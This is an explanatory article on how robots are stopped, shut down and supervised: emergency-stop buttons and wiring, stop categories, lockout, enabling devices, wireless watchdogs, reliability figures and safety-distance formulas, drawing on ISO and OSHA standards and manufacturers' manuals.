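# Emergency stops, automatic shutdown and human supervision of robots

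## What does it mean to stop, switch off or supervise a robot?

Robots that work near people commonly have three safeguards that keep people in charge. A stop button sits within reach. Sensors and control circuits halt the machine automatically when a person comes too close or conditions leave the limits the designers planned for. A person also supervises the robot, which may mean watching it, approving some of its actions or testing its safety equipment from time to time. Factory arms, mobile robots, humanoids and driverless cars all use some version of these safeguards.

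A "stopped" robot may be holding still with its motors powered, its motors may have lost power, or someone may have padlocked its electricity supply off. Each state poses a different risk to a person standing next to the robot, and engineers have a separate name for each.

### One arm, four ways to halt it

One example of a robot is a jointed factory arm that picks metal parts out of a bin and holds each one out to a worker. Motors drive the joints, a gripper at the end holds the part, and a laser scanner monitors the floor around the base. The arm moves quickly when nobody is near and slowly when it hands over a part.

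An *emergency stop* is a stop that a person triggers by hand, usually with a red button, to end or reduce a danger. If the worker's sleeve catches in the gripper, the worker or a colleague can press the button to halt the arm. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for this function from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The function must be available at all times and override every other operation of the machine. The arm must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset alone must not set it moving again. The design must also let people press the button without first working out what will happen.

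A safety device, such as a scanner or a light curtain, triggers a *protective stop* without anyone pressing a button. If the worker steps towards the bin while the arm is swinging at full speed, the scanner detects the worker's legs and the arm halts. A protective stop can be narrower than an emergency stop. It only has to end the hazardous movements that the safety device covers, so a conveyor on the far side of the bin might keep running. It may also be inactive in some modes. The robot maker ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) describes one protective-stop input that works only in automatic mode and another that works in both automatic and manual modes, as the emergency stop does.

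A *normal stop* is the ordinary way to halt a robot, for example at the end of a shift. The arm comes to rest and keeps hold of its part. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, says in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the 2025 robot standards call for a safety function for normal stops, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. ABB's *What is a safety stop or protective stop?*, written for a small two-armed robot, advises against using a safety stop for routine halts because it adds wear to the arm.

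None of these stops protects a technician who reaches into the arm to replace a worn cable. That job requires *lockout*, which means isolating a machine from its energy sources and locking it in that state so that nobody can restart it during the work. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial*, from the US workplace safety agency, sets out the sequence. The technician shuts the arm down, isolates it (for example, by opening a disconnect switch), locks the switch, and releases or restrains any remaining energy, such as compressed air in the gripper line or the weight of a raised arm. The technician then verifies that the isolation has worked before starting on the cable.

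Pressing an emergency stop button does not make a robot safe to service. OSHA does not count push buttons as energy-isolating devices, because they act on the control circuit and do not physically block the energy. ISO also does not accept the emergency stop as a way to prevent unexpected start-up. Unexpected start-up has injured people. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* describes an accident in which a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch during servicing and the robot struck a maintenance worker's hand.

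### Stop categories, and the part in the gripper

"Emergency", "protective" and "normal" describe why an arm stops and what triggered it. A separate scale, the *stop category*, describes how it stops. Universal Robots' *Glossary* gives the three categories as they apply to that manufacturer's own light arms:

| Stop category | Motor power | Movement until standstill | After standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
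| 0 | Off at once | Every joint brakes as fast as it can; the arm may leave its programmed path | Motors dead |
| 1 | On while braking, then off | Controlled braking along the programmed path | Motors dead |
| 2 | On throughout | Controlled braking | Motors live; the safety control monitors that the arm stays put |

A category 0 stop leaves nothing to drive the arm, but it may not be the safest choice, because removing power from a motor does not in itself brake it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes a drive that coasts to a stop, and warns that weight and other outside forces may make separate brakes necessary. Without brakes, an arm stretched out over a table would sink onto it. Even with brakes, the arm can swing off its path, which is dangerous if the path runs through a narrow gap between the worker and a steel post.

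A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but it leaves the motors powered for a little longer and relies on the control system to brake properly. That is risky when the control system itself has failed, so Universal Robots uses category 0 for faults in the safety-related controls and for breaches of a safety limit.

A category 2 stop suits the handover itself, where the worker may step in every minute. According to OSHA, keeping the power on speeds up the restart and reduces wear on the hardware, and the arm may resume by itself once the sensors detect that nobody is in the space. The worker stands beside an arm that still has power and depends on the monitoring, which must trigger an immediate stop if anything moves.

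Whether the robot keeps hold of the metal part depends mostly on the gripper. A gripper that clamps with a spring keeps its hold without power. One that relies on compressed air, vacuum or an electromagnet may let go if the stop also shuts off its supply. In a category 0 stop, the part could then fly off while the arm is still moving. In a category 1 stop, it would more likely drop from an arm at rest. In a category 2 stop, the gripper would normally keep its supply and its grip. ISO allows for this problem by noting that magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running through an emergency stop. Some dropped loads matter much more than others. The second part of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which covers complete robot installations, contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues.

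Manufacturers pair stop types and categories in different ways. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop and category 0, 1 or 2 for a protective stop. ABB's larger controllers default to category 0 for an emergency stop and category 1 for a protective stop, but on its two-armed robot a protective stop is category 0. A worker who sees "protective stop" on a display therefore cannot tell from those words whether the arm has power.

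### When is a halted robot safe?

A *safe state* is the condition a machine should reach after a stop, in which it no longer endangers anyone. For the example arm, this usually means standing still with the brakes on and the part in the gripper. But if the arm has pinned the worker's hand against the table, standing still keeps the hand pinned. ISO therefore does not let the emergency stop impair functions that release trapped people.

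Engineers call a machine *fail-passive* if its safe state needs no power and no computation. An arm on a fixed base comes close if its brakes engage when the power fails and its gripper holds by spring force. A two-legged robot is far from fail-passive because it needs power and continuous computation to stay upright. A humanoid that loses both may fall on someone nearby.

Some robots cannot reach a fully safe state. A driverless car that develops a fault on a motorway cannot simply switch itself off, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is also a hazard. Its designers aim instead for a *minimal risk condition*, the least dangerous state a robot can reach when it cannot carry on, such as being parked off the road. That state depends on which parts still work. The car may be able to reach the hard shoulder if its steering and brakes work, but it may have to stop in the lane if only the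 brakes do.

The *design limits* of a robot are the conditions of place, weather, people and task for which its makers designed it. (For driverless cars the usual term is operational design domain, which might be certain streets in certain weather.) The first part of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), on the robot arm itself, illustrates such limits for factories. It covers workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, and it leaves out severe conditions beyond the manufacturer's specifications, such as extreme climates, freezers and strong magnetic fields. A child who wanders up to the example arm takes it outside its design limits even if every component works. An automatic stop helps only if a sensor can detect that the robot is outside its limits, and a scanner set up to detect legs may be unable to tell a child's from an adult's.

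### Why the red button comes late in the order of measures

Machine-safety engineers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first remove hazards by design, then guard against those that remain, and then inform and train the people who use the machine. According to OSHA, the manufacturer and the integrator (the company that builds the arm into a workplace) bear most of the responsibility, and the employer comes last.

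For the example arm, design might mean choosing a model too light and slow to injure anyone, with rounded edges and padding. Guarding would mean installing a fence with an interlocked door, or the scanner. Informing and training would mean providing signs, written procedures and instruction, along with protective gear in case the other measures fail.

The order makes sense because a light arm stays light even when nobody is paying attention, while training works only if people remember it and have time to apply it. OSHA says the most common human error is over-familiarity, where people get used to a machine and put themselves in a dangerous position while programming or repairing it. It also warns that workers in a hurry to resume production skip steps. The order isn't absolute, since protective gear can be the best protection against a hazard such as heat.

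The emergency stop does not fit neatly into this scheme. ISO classes it as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguarding. In the draft revision of its general standard on machine risk, ISO places complementary measures after guards and protective devices but before information for users.

The argument for ranking the button there is that a fence protects people before they are in danger, while the button does nothing until somebody has recognised the danger and pressed it. That person needs a free hand and must be close by. The worker with a sleeve caught in the gripper may not have time to press the button or be able to reach it. If a factory removed the scanner because it already had a button, it would be giving up a device that responds every time and relying on a person to notice the danger, when that person might be looking at the bin.

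Protective stops also have a higher default reliability target than emergency stops. Engineers grade a safety function by *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest), based largely on its rate of dangerous failures per hour. IBF Solutions reports that the default in the 2025 standard is d for a protective stop and c for an emergency stop. An emergency stop can be more reliable than its default requires. Doosan Robotics rates the one on its arm at level e, with about one dangerous failure in 35 million hours, compared with one in 5.6 million for its protective stop at level d. With hardware this reliable, a failure to stop the robot is much more likely to come from the person than from the circuit.

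### Three jobs for a person

A *supervisor* is a person, on site or remote, who watches one or more robots and may intervene. "Human supervision" covers at least three jobs, and a company can do one well and neglect another.

One is acting in an emergency. Here the arm keeps moving unless the person does something, so inattention is dangerous.

Another kind of supervision is approving or helping during operation. Here designers can reverse that default, so that the robot moves only while a person allows it. The German accident insurance body DGUV points out that people often can't cut the power while setting up a machine or clearing a fault, because they need it to move. Instead they run it at limited speed, frequently with an *enabling device*, a hand-held switch that the person must keep in its middle position for the robot to move. The arm stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard in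 fright. OSHA gives a maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second for this kind of work. It also describes hand guiding, in which a worker presses a control while leading the arm to a heavy box and then to a truck, and the arm moves only under that direction. If a distracted worker lets go, the only loss is some production time.

The remaining job is to check the system periodically, even when nothing seems wrong. OSHA recommends testing how well the robot stops and whether the safety distances are still right. It also suggests comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed those settings. For lockout, OSHA requires an inspection at least once a year by an authorised employee who is not involved in the procedure being inspected. These checks catch faults that nobody would see by watching the arm work. For instance, if someone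 fits a heavier gripper, the arm may need more distance to stop, and the scanner's old zone may be too small.

### The chain from danger to safety

For any stop to prevent harm, six things have to happen in order. With the example arm and a person at the button, they are:

1. A danger arises: the gripper catches the worker's sleeve.
2. Someone notices it, which requires looking in the right direction and understanding what the movement means.
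3. That person triggers the stop, with a button near enough to reach.
4. The signal arrives. A broken wire or a lost radio link can prevent this, unless the designers have added a *watchdog*, a timer that stops the robot if an expected signal fails to arrive.
5. The robot halts, after a distance that depends on its speed, its load and its brakes.
6. The halted robot is safe, for the worker and for anyone else nearby.

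If one link is missing, the stop fails, and a slow link may be as bad. Suppose the arm moves at one metre per second and the worker takes a second and a half to notice the danger and hit the button. The arm travels a metre and a half before braking begins. At 250 millimetres per second, it travels about 38 centimetres in the same time, which may still be too far if the worker's hand is already in the gripper.

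A scanner can notice a danger and trigger a stop in place of a person, and much faster, but only if it can register the danger. It probably can't register a caught sleeve. Lockout and safe design prevent the danger from arising. A faster stop doesn't help a worker whose hand is under a robot arm that has already stopped. To free the hand, the arm must move again in the right direction or someone must push it off.

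## How does an emergency stop work?

Suppose the example arm catches the worker's sleeve and a colleague hits the red button. Pressing the button forces electrical contacts apart. A safety controller detects the change and opens two heavy-duty switches called contactors. This cuts the power to the motors, and the brakes bring the joints to rest. Most of the engineering goes into making this sequence work when one of the parts has already failed.

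### The button

ISO calls for a red button, on a yellow background where practical, with no words or symbols on either. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide that quotes the standard clause by clause, explains that someone who cannot read a label might hesitate, and that people probably recognise the colours faster than text. The arrow showing which way to twist the button to release it should be nearly the same colour as the button, because a person in a hurry could mistake it for an instruction on how to press.

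An emergency stop button usually has a mushroom-shaped head. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), which interprets EU machinery law, does not accept the flap stop fitted to some bench drills as an emergency stop. This is a yellow flap with a red mushroom head that covers ordinary start and stop buttons. Hitting the flap just presses the stop button underneath, and the flap can stay open, so the stop isn't always available. The guidance also excludes light curtains, laser scanners and pressure mats, so a machine that has them still needs an emergency stop button.

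Siemens' *Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014) adds that the button must latch whenever its contacts switch, even briefly. This prevents a glancing blow to the button from stopping the robot only for a moment.

Pressing an emergency stop button breaks a circuit. Current flows through the button the whole time the robot is running, so a cut wire has the same effect as a press. If the contacts inside the button weld together, they could keep the circuit closed even when someone presses it. Emergency stop buttons therefore use *positive opening*, in which the push itself forces the contacts apart mechanically and breaks any weld.

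### From the button to the brakes

A short circuit is a worse fault than a cut wire. If damaged insulation lets two wires touch, current can bypass the button, and the controller receives a normal signal even when someone presses it. More reliable designs therefore give the button a second set of contacts with its own wiring. The safety controller monitors both channels and stops the robot if either one opens. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, no single fault can disable the stop with this duplication.

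The controller then releases the contactors. A contactor is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed, and it springs open when the magnet loses its current. Heavy currents can weld a contactor shut too, so the more reliable circuits put two in series, and either one can cut the power and stop the robot alone. Each contactor also has a *mirror contact*, a small extra contact that cannot close while the main one is closed. The controller reads the mirror contacts through a feedback circuit. If one contactor has welded, its mirror contact stays open and the controller blocks the next start.

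ISO requires an emergency stop to reach at least performance level c. Siemens shows a circuit that can do this with only one channel and one contactor, but if that contactor welds shut, the motors could keep running.

How the arm slows down depends on the stop category. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, notes that the electrical standard for machines generally requires category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, with an exception where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the robot monitors its own standstill. In a category 1 stop, the controller described in ABB's *Product manual* (2018) removes the power after about a second of braking. A category 1 stop does not always keep the arm on its path. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) lists a separate "path maintaining" variant for robots whose controllers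 guarantee this.

Most of the delay between someone pressing the button and the robot coming to rest is mechanical. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test cell at Siemens, the signal takes 4 to 10 milliseconds to pass through the input module and the safety controller takes 15 to 40 milliseconds to process it. The arm in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) took 0.1 seconds to react to a stop signal and another 0.43 seconds to come to rest. In those 0.53 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed engineers assume when they position safety devices, would cover 85 centimetres. The time the person takes to react and press the button adds to the delay.

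Parts of the robot remain electrically live after an emergency stop because the contactors cut only the power that can cause movement. Electric shock hazards require a different function, *emergency switching off*, which disconnects the supply to all or part of an installation.

### The reset must not restart the robot

Restarting the arm takes at least two deliberate actions, releasing the button and then pressing start. Between the two, the controller checks that the button's contacts have closed again and that the contactors had opened.

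Siemens requires a *monitored start* for emergency stops at the highest performance level. The controller checks for a change in the start button's signal, so a worker cannot bypass the separate start step by jamming the button down. The emergency stop must also be released at the emergency stop button itself. Someone at a distant console must not be able to restart the robot while the hazard remains, because they may not see a worker whose sleeve is caught in the gripper.

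The machine's instructions must tell people to find out why somebody pressed the button before they release it. This is a weaker safeguard than the wiring because it depends on people reading and following the instructions. If the colleague pressed the button and then ran for help, the next person to arrive would find the arm stopped, with nothing to explain why.

Some older buttons need a key to release them. ISO now advises against these because people leave the key in the button, where it can injure the hand of the next person who hits the button. IDEC suggests padlocks instead. Each worker who enters the danger zone presses the button and hangs a personal lock on it, so nobody can reset it while anyone is inside.

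Padlocking the button is better than leaving it unlocked, but IDEC goes too far in suggesting that workers can ensure their own safety this way. A padlocked button still acts only on the control circuit, so it cannot replace lockout. The European Commission observes that padlocks more typically go on switches that isolate the equipment from its electricity supply.

### Where the buttons go and what each one stops

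ISO's basic rule is one emergency stop at every operator control station, unless the risk assessment shows that a station does not need one. Others may be needed, depending on the assessment, at entrances and exits, at loading points, and wherever people have to reach into the machine. Hand-operated buttons should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor or platform, and people must be able to reach them directly and safely. The example arm would probably need one button at the control panel and another beside the bin, where the worker can press it without leaning across the arm's path.

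A button within easy reach is also easy to press by accident. The first remedy is to move it away from busy walkways. Since 2015, ISO has also allowed a protective collar around the button, but only where it is necessary and other measures are impracticable. The European Commission in principle rejects collars that fully enclose the button unless tests show that people can still press it properly.

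Several buttons are simple to wire because one loop of current can pass through all of them, and any button can break it. Siemens allows this even at the highest performance level because it assumes that people press only one emergency stop at a time. If two were pressed at once, one could hide a fault in the other. Guard doors are often open at the same time, so Siemens does not allow their switches to share a loop at that level.

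The *span of control* of a button is the machinery it stops. By default this is the whole machine. ISO allows smaller spans where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. For instance, a conveyor that carries hot castings past the arm might be more dangerous stopped than moving. Designers who divide an installation must make each button's span clear at the button. Pressing a button must not increase the risk in any part of the installation, or prevent someone from stopping another part.

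Dividing machinery into separate spans of control, each with its own emergency stop, is hard to reconcile with ISO's rule that nobody should have to think through the effects before pressing the button. A colleague who sees a worker's sleeve caught in a robot arm has to choose the right button, and a wrong choice leaves the arm running. This is a good reason to keep the number of spans small, even if unnecessary stops reduce production somewhat.

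### The enabling device

When a technician stands next to the arm to program it, a stop button on the wall may be too far away. The enabling device is a switch that the technician holds and can use to stop the arm. Universal Robots builds it into the *teach pendant*, the hand-held panel for programming the arm. The arm moves only while the switch is in its middle position.

The third position, fully squeezed, stops the arm if a frightened technician clenches the switch instead of letting go. A simple hold-to-run switch would keep the arm moving when clenched. With three positions, both letting go and clenching trigger the stop, so the technician does not have to remember where the stop button is or decide to press it.

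On these arms, the enabling device triggers a category 2 stop, while the emergency stop is category 1. According to IBF Solutions, the default reliability target for the enabling function in the 2025 robot standard is level d, one grade above the emergency stop. The higher target makes sense because the technician relies on the enabling device throughout the job, while the emergency stop may go unused for months.

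The 2011 edition left the enabling device optional for arms that limit their own force. The 2025 edition makes it mandatory, and no arm may move in manual mode without it. Even so, the device doesn't protect a second person working on the far side of the arm unless the technician sees the danger and reacts.

### Wireless buttons

Some emergency stop buttons use radio, because cables get in the way of people who walk around a robot, and mobile robots cannot trail one at all. A radio button cannot stop the robot by interrupting a current, as a wired one does, so it sends a constant stream of messages that permit the robot to run. A watchdog timer on the robot stops it when the messages cease. The robot therefore also stops if the button's battery runs flat, its transmitter breaks or a thick wall blocks the signal. Safety protocols such as PROFIsafe also number the messages and attach a checksum,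 so that the receiver can detect lost, repeated or corrupted ones.

*Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot with a remote stop that cuts power if no message arrives for 300 milliseconds. At one metre per second, the robot would travel 30 centimetres before the power went off. A shorter limit would reduce this distance, but brief radio dropouts would then cause more unnecessary stops.

The robot's designers switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings, including behind a pillar at 3 metres and through a building wall at 12 metres. They found it reliable in all of them, and report that in the worst case the delay doubled the human reaction time. The result is encouraging but limited, because they timed how long the power took to return after a release, as a stand-in for how long a stop signal takes to arrive, and because 12 metres is a short range for a rescue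 robot. Even 5,000 successes in a row would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one in 1,700.

A watchdog doesn't stop people from pressing a disconnected button, which looks exactly like a working one. A factory may use one pluggable pendant for several robots. Someone who sees the example arm go wrong could grab a pendant from a bench and press a red button that stops another robot or does nothing.

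ISO therefore requires at least one emergency stop that is permanently available on the machine itself. Manufacturers must also take at least one further measure to keep people from mistaking an inactive button for an active one. They can make the button light up only when it is active, fit a cover that closes over it when it is inactive, or provide proper storage for disconnected pendants. Storage is the weakest measure because it works only if people put the pendant away.

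### How engineers calculate reliability

Engineers rate an emergency stop by how often it has a *dangerous failure*, meaning one that would leave the robot running when someone presses the button. A fault that halts the robot for no reason does not count. Engineers divide the circuit into detection (the button), evaluation (the safety controller) and reaction (the contactors), estimate a failure rate for each, and add the rates, because a dangerous failure in any of the three can keep the stop from working.

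Manufacturers supply a failure rate for electronic parts. For parts that wear out with switching, the rate has to be calculated from how often they switch. Suppose a tenth of a batch of contactors fail within a million operations, and half of those failures are dangerous. At a constant failure rate, that is roughly one dangerous failure per 20 million operations. A contactor that switches ten times a day would average one dangerous failure in about 5,500 years, and one that switches every minute would average one in about 38 years.

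Engineers then account for duplication and monitoring. Two contactors in series fail dangerously only if both are stuck closed at the same time, and the feedback circuit usually detects the first fault before the second occurs. Duplication reduces the risk less than this suggests, because a single cause, such as overheating, can make both contactors fail.

Ding and colleagues cite a worked example from Siemens for an emergency stop with two contactors. They use it as a contrast to a humanoid robot, which would fall over if contactors cut its power. The example assumes that monitoring catches at least 99% of dangerous failures in the button and the contactors. It gives the dangerous failures per hour under two standard methods:

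| Part of the circuit | Hardware | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The ISO total works out to an average of one dangerous failure every 136 million hours or so, which is roughly 15,500 years of continuous running. A company running 10,000 such robots continuously should expect one about every year and a half. About two-thirds of the total comes from the safety controller and its modules.

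The IEC method gives about 9,200 years for the same design, mainly because it rates the contactors five times worse. Both results qualify for the highest grade, but the gap between them suggests the figures are accurate only to within a factor of about two.

The calculation also ends with the contactors, so it leaves out the brakes, which halt the motion in a category 0 stop. It applies only to these components, and Siemens tells designers to check assumptions such as how often the parts switch. If several motors together create the danger, the calculation should include the switching devices for all of them.

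A much larger omission is the person who has to press the button. Suppose that nobody presses it in time in one emergency out of ten, that technicians test the circuit once a year, and that nothing reveals a fault between tests. The chance that the circuit is not working at any given moment is then about one in 31,000, so the stop would fail some 3,000 times more often because of the person than because of the circuit. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the person would still be the more common cause of failure if the true figure were much lower.

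The figure also doesn't measure whether pressing the button helps. Even if the circuit works perfectly, a hand that is already pinned stays pinned when the robot stops. ISO allows an emergency stop to also trigger a reversal of movement, which might release the hand, but its emergency-stop standard does not cover how to design the reversal.

### A software stop and a power cut on the same robot

Two red emergency stop buttons can leave a robot in very different states. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that had both a software stop and a power cut. The robot has two arms and a movable head on a wheeled base, and weighs about 140 kilograms. It copies the movements of a distant operator, who sits strapped into a pair of motorised arms.

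The robot's software stop is a wireless button. When someone presses it, the arms and head hold their position and the base loses its drive power, so a person can push the robot away. The hardware stop is a button on the robot itself that cuts the battery power, which shuts down everything, including the motors, the sensors and the control computer.

The software stop is gentler and probably the better choice in most incidents. It puts the arms into a mode that lets helpers move them by hand, which matters if an arm is pressing against somebody. The operator's station has a similar pair of stops. Cutting the power there makes mechanical brakes lock every joint, which could itself be a problem for a person strapped into the device.

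The power cut is for when the electronics no longer respond. The robot's control computer froze completely once during testing, and a stop that depends on a frozen computer may do nothing. Disconnecting the battery requires neither the computer nor a radio link. However, someone has to be close enough to reach the button, and the robot loses its cameras and must restart.

In a factory, the software stop might not qualify as an emergency stop because it holds the arms still under power. This resembles a category 2 stop, which the electrical standard allows for an emergency stop only by exception.

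Lenz and colleagues also modified the arms to restart automatically after their own protective stops, such as when the operator had struck an object at speed. The arms do not restart automatically while someone has the emergency stop engaged, so a person's decision to stop the robot takes priority.

### Why the emergency stop is a poor off switch

Universal Robots advises against using the red emergency stop button for routine stops. The button is often the easiest control on a robot to find, which makes it tempting to press at the end of a shift, but each press wears the contactors and brakes. If people press it far more often than the designer assumed, the calculated reliability no longer holds.

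Routine use also makes a proper inspection before a reset less likely. A crew that presses the button every evening will get used to releasing it every morning without looking around, and may do the same when a colleague has pressed it because of a cracked gripper.

Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, crews can use a safety-rated normal stop instead of the emergency stop. EU law already required machines to have an ordinary stop control, as IBF Solutions points out, but the new edition also treats it as a safety function. This seems sensible, because people are less likely to press the emergency stop if another control stops the robot properly.

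Discouraging routine use of the emergency stop can make workers hesitate in an emergency. If a supervisor complains about every press, a worker who is unsure whether the arm is malfunctioning may wait too long. Companies would do better to discourage workers from using the button for the evening shutdown, but accept false alarms without comment. They should also keep pressing the button in planned tests, because in a two-channel circuit, a short circuit across one pair of wires may go unnoticed until somebody presses the button and only one channel opens.

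## How does a robot stop itself when conditions leave its design limits?

A robot can stop itself if a sensor measures something about the robot or its surroundings and the controller stops the robot when the measurement crosses a limit. Engineers have to decide in advance what to measure and where to set the limit. This is easy for detecting an interrupted light beam, but much harder for detecting a scene that differs from everything the robot's software was trained on.

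### A person crosses a light curtain

A light curtain is a row of parallel light beams between two posts. When a person reaches or walks through it, a beam breaks and the controller stops the arm. The arm takes time to come to rest, so the curtain has to stand far enough away that the person can't get to the arm first. The standard ISO 13855 gives a formula for this distance, which engineers have long written as:

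S = K × T + C

S is the distance between the curtain and the nearest point the moving arm can reach. K is the speed of the approaching person, and T is the time from the beam breaking to the arm standing still, so the person covers K × T while the arm is stopping. C allows for any part of the body already past the curtain when a beam breaks, because fingers can slip between two beams before the hand blocks one.

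For a curtain that a person approaches head-on, C = 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the thickness in millimetres of the thinnest rod the curtain reliably detects. When d is 14, C is zero because the curtain detects even a finger. When d is 30, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres.

Suppose the example arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, a little less than the arm in *Safe physical HRI*. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, K is 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching hand and 1,600 for a walking person. The faster speed gives S = 1,128 millimetres. Where that result exceeds 500 millimetres, designers may use the walking speed instead, as long as they keep at least 500 millimetres. So:

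S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 millimetres

Every extra tenth of a second of total stopping time adds 16 centimetres. Designers either measure this time on the real machine, taking the slowest of ten stops, or calculate it by adding the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance.

The formula has its own design limits. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 or older. Someone running at three metres per second would cross the last 800 millimetres in about 0.27 seconds, while the arm was still moving. The distance also doesn't protect people from a part that flies out of the gripper.

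A gap of 928 millimetres also leaves enough room for a person to stand between the curtain and the arm. A worker who has walked all the way through the curtain no longer blocks a beam, so a colleague outside could reset the arm while the worker is still inside. ISO therefore requires additional measures against a restart wherever a whole person fits inside. A scanner covering the floor between the curtain and the arm, for example, could keep detecting the worker.

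### What the current edition changes

The third edition of ISO 13855, published in November 2024, replaced the 2010 edition and changed the formula to S = K × T + DDS + Z. DDS, which replaces C, is the distance a body part can reach over, under or through the safeguard before triggering it. Z adds allowances for factors such as measurement errors.

The new edition also covers devices that detect objects between 40 and 55 millimetres thick, for which DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives the reaching distance as 12 × (d − 40) + 208 millimetres. At 40 millimetres, this and the older expression both give 208 millimetres, so the two rules agree at that point. The 928 millimetres for the 30-millimetre curtain therefore appears to remain correct, provided that nothing in Z applies.

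If the smallest object a device can detect is larger than 55 millimetres, the reaching distance increases sharply, because the device may miss a whole arm. DGUV gives the example of a camera system that hangs above a robot and monitors a cylinder of space around it. The calculation uses walking speed, a response time of 0.3 seconds and 50 millimetres of position error. It also adds the size of the smallest detectable object, because a body part may have to enter the zone completely before the cameras detect it.

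| Smallest object detected | Body part that may reach in first | Reaching distance | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | Forearm and hand | 388 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | Outstretched arm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | Outstretched arm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

Improving the cameras from 200 to 70 millimetres saves only 13 centimetres of floor, while the next 15 millimetres of improvement save almost half a metre. The cylinder has to end above the floor so that the cameras don't register the floor as an obstacle. Someone could crawl through this gap, so ISO normally limits it to 200 millimetres.

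Mobile robots complicate the calculation because they move towards the person, so the 2024 edition adds a term for the distance the robot travels before it stops. A robot moving at one metre per second might need 0.2 seconds to react and another half a second to brake to a halt. It would roll 20 centimetres before braking and 25 centimetres while braking. A person walking towards it would cover 112 centimetres in the same 0.7 seconds, so the scanner would have to detect the person at least 157 centimetres away, before any allowance for reach and errors. Worn brakes increase the robot's stopping distance, and Z includes a supplement for them.

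The result depends on an accurate stopping time. In the humanoid test cell of Ding and colleagues, a light curtain guards the one open side, and the robot takes 0.3 to 1 second to settle into a balanced stand. They put the worst-case total stopping time at about 1.1 seconds. That figure appears to include the usual radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system tolerates 192 milliseconds of radio silence before it reacts. With the longer delay, the total is nearer 1.27 seconds, and a walking person would cover another quarter of a metre in the extra time.

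### Speed, force and position limits

A robot arm continuously measures its joint angles, so its controller can easily detect when the arm moves too fast or reaches too far. A jump in motor current or a force sensor reading can show that the arm is pushing against something. Choosing the limit is harder, because a limit that protects a person's chest may be too high to protect their face.

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe a two-armed robot that solders cables onto electric motors on a working production line. They all work for Neuromeka, which owns the factory. A laser scanner monitors the space around the unfenced robot, and a neural network (software trained on examples) estimates which parts of that space contain a person or object. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed when somebody comes near the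 table and stops when somebody reaches into its working area.

At the reduced speed, the faster arm carries at most 0.295 joules of kinetic energy. Kim and colleagues apply limits of 0.49 joules for a hand, 1.6 for the chest and 0.11 for the face. The arm's maximum energy is within the limits for the hand and chest but about 2.7 times the limit for the face. They consider a blow to the face unlikely because the arm works between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below head height. However, a worker who bends down to look at a solder joint would bring their face into range.

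Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so slowing the arm to about 43% of normal speed would also meet the face limit. This requires changing only one setting, and would probably be worth the lost time wherever workers lean over the table.

A robot that reaches a force limit can sometimes back off and retry instead of making a protective stop. When a cable sticks on the edge of its hole, a sensor under the motor registers the load, and the robot pulls the cable back by 2.5 to 4 millimetres and tries again. Retrying makes sense for a stuck cable, but a hand under the gripper might register as the same load, and a second push would then be the wrong response.

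### When the signal disappears

A robot that loses contact with its remote control is dangerous if it keeps following its last instruction. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, found that their robots did this in early tests. The robots were two rubbish bins on wheels, which researchers standing nearby secretly steered with gamepads for about 20 hours in public squares in Manhattan and Brooklyn.

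The team used a hold-to-run control because it seemed impractical to chase a moving bin and press a red button on it. The motors ran only while the operator held down a button. This works only while the radio link is up. When a bin went out of range just before a stop command arrived, its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received, and software at the operator's end could no longer reach the bin to stop it.

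The solution was a watchdog on the motor controller board that shuts the motors down after one second without a command. Someone then has to clear the lock before the bin can move again. The location matters because a watchdog at the operator's end would depend on the same broken link as the stop command.

A one-second delay is long in a crowd, because a bin rolling at one metre per second would travel a metre before its motors shut down.

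A simple watchdog also responds only when messages stop arriving. If the operator's program froze and kept repeating the last joystick position, the board would keep receiving messages and the bin would keep rolling. Numbering the messages doesn't entirely solve this, because a faulty program can put a new number on an old command. Bu and colleagues recommend discarding old commands that pile up during a delay, which solves the related problem of a robot working through outdated instructions.

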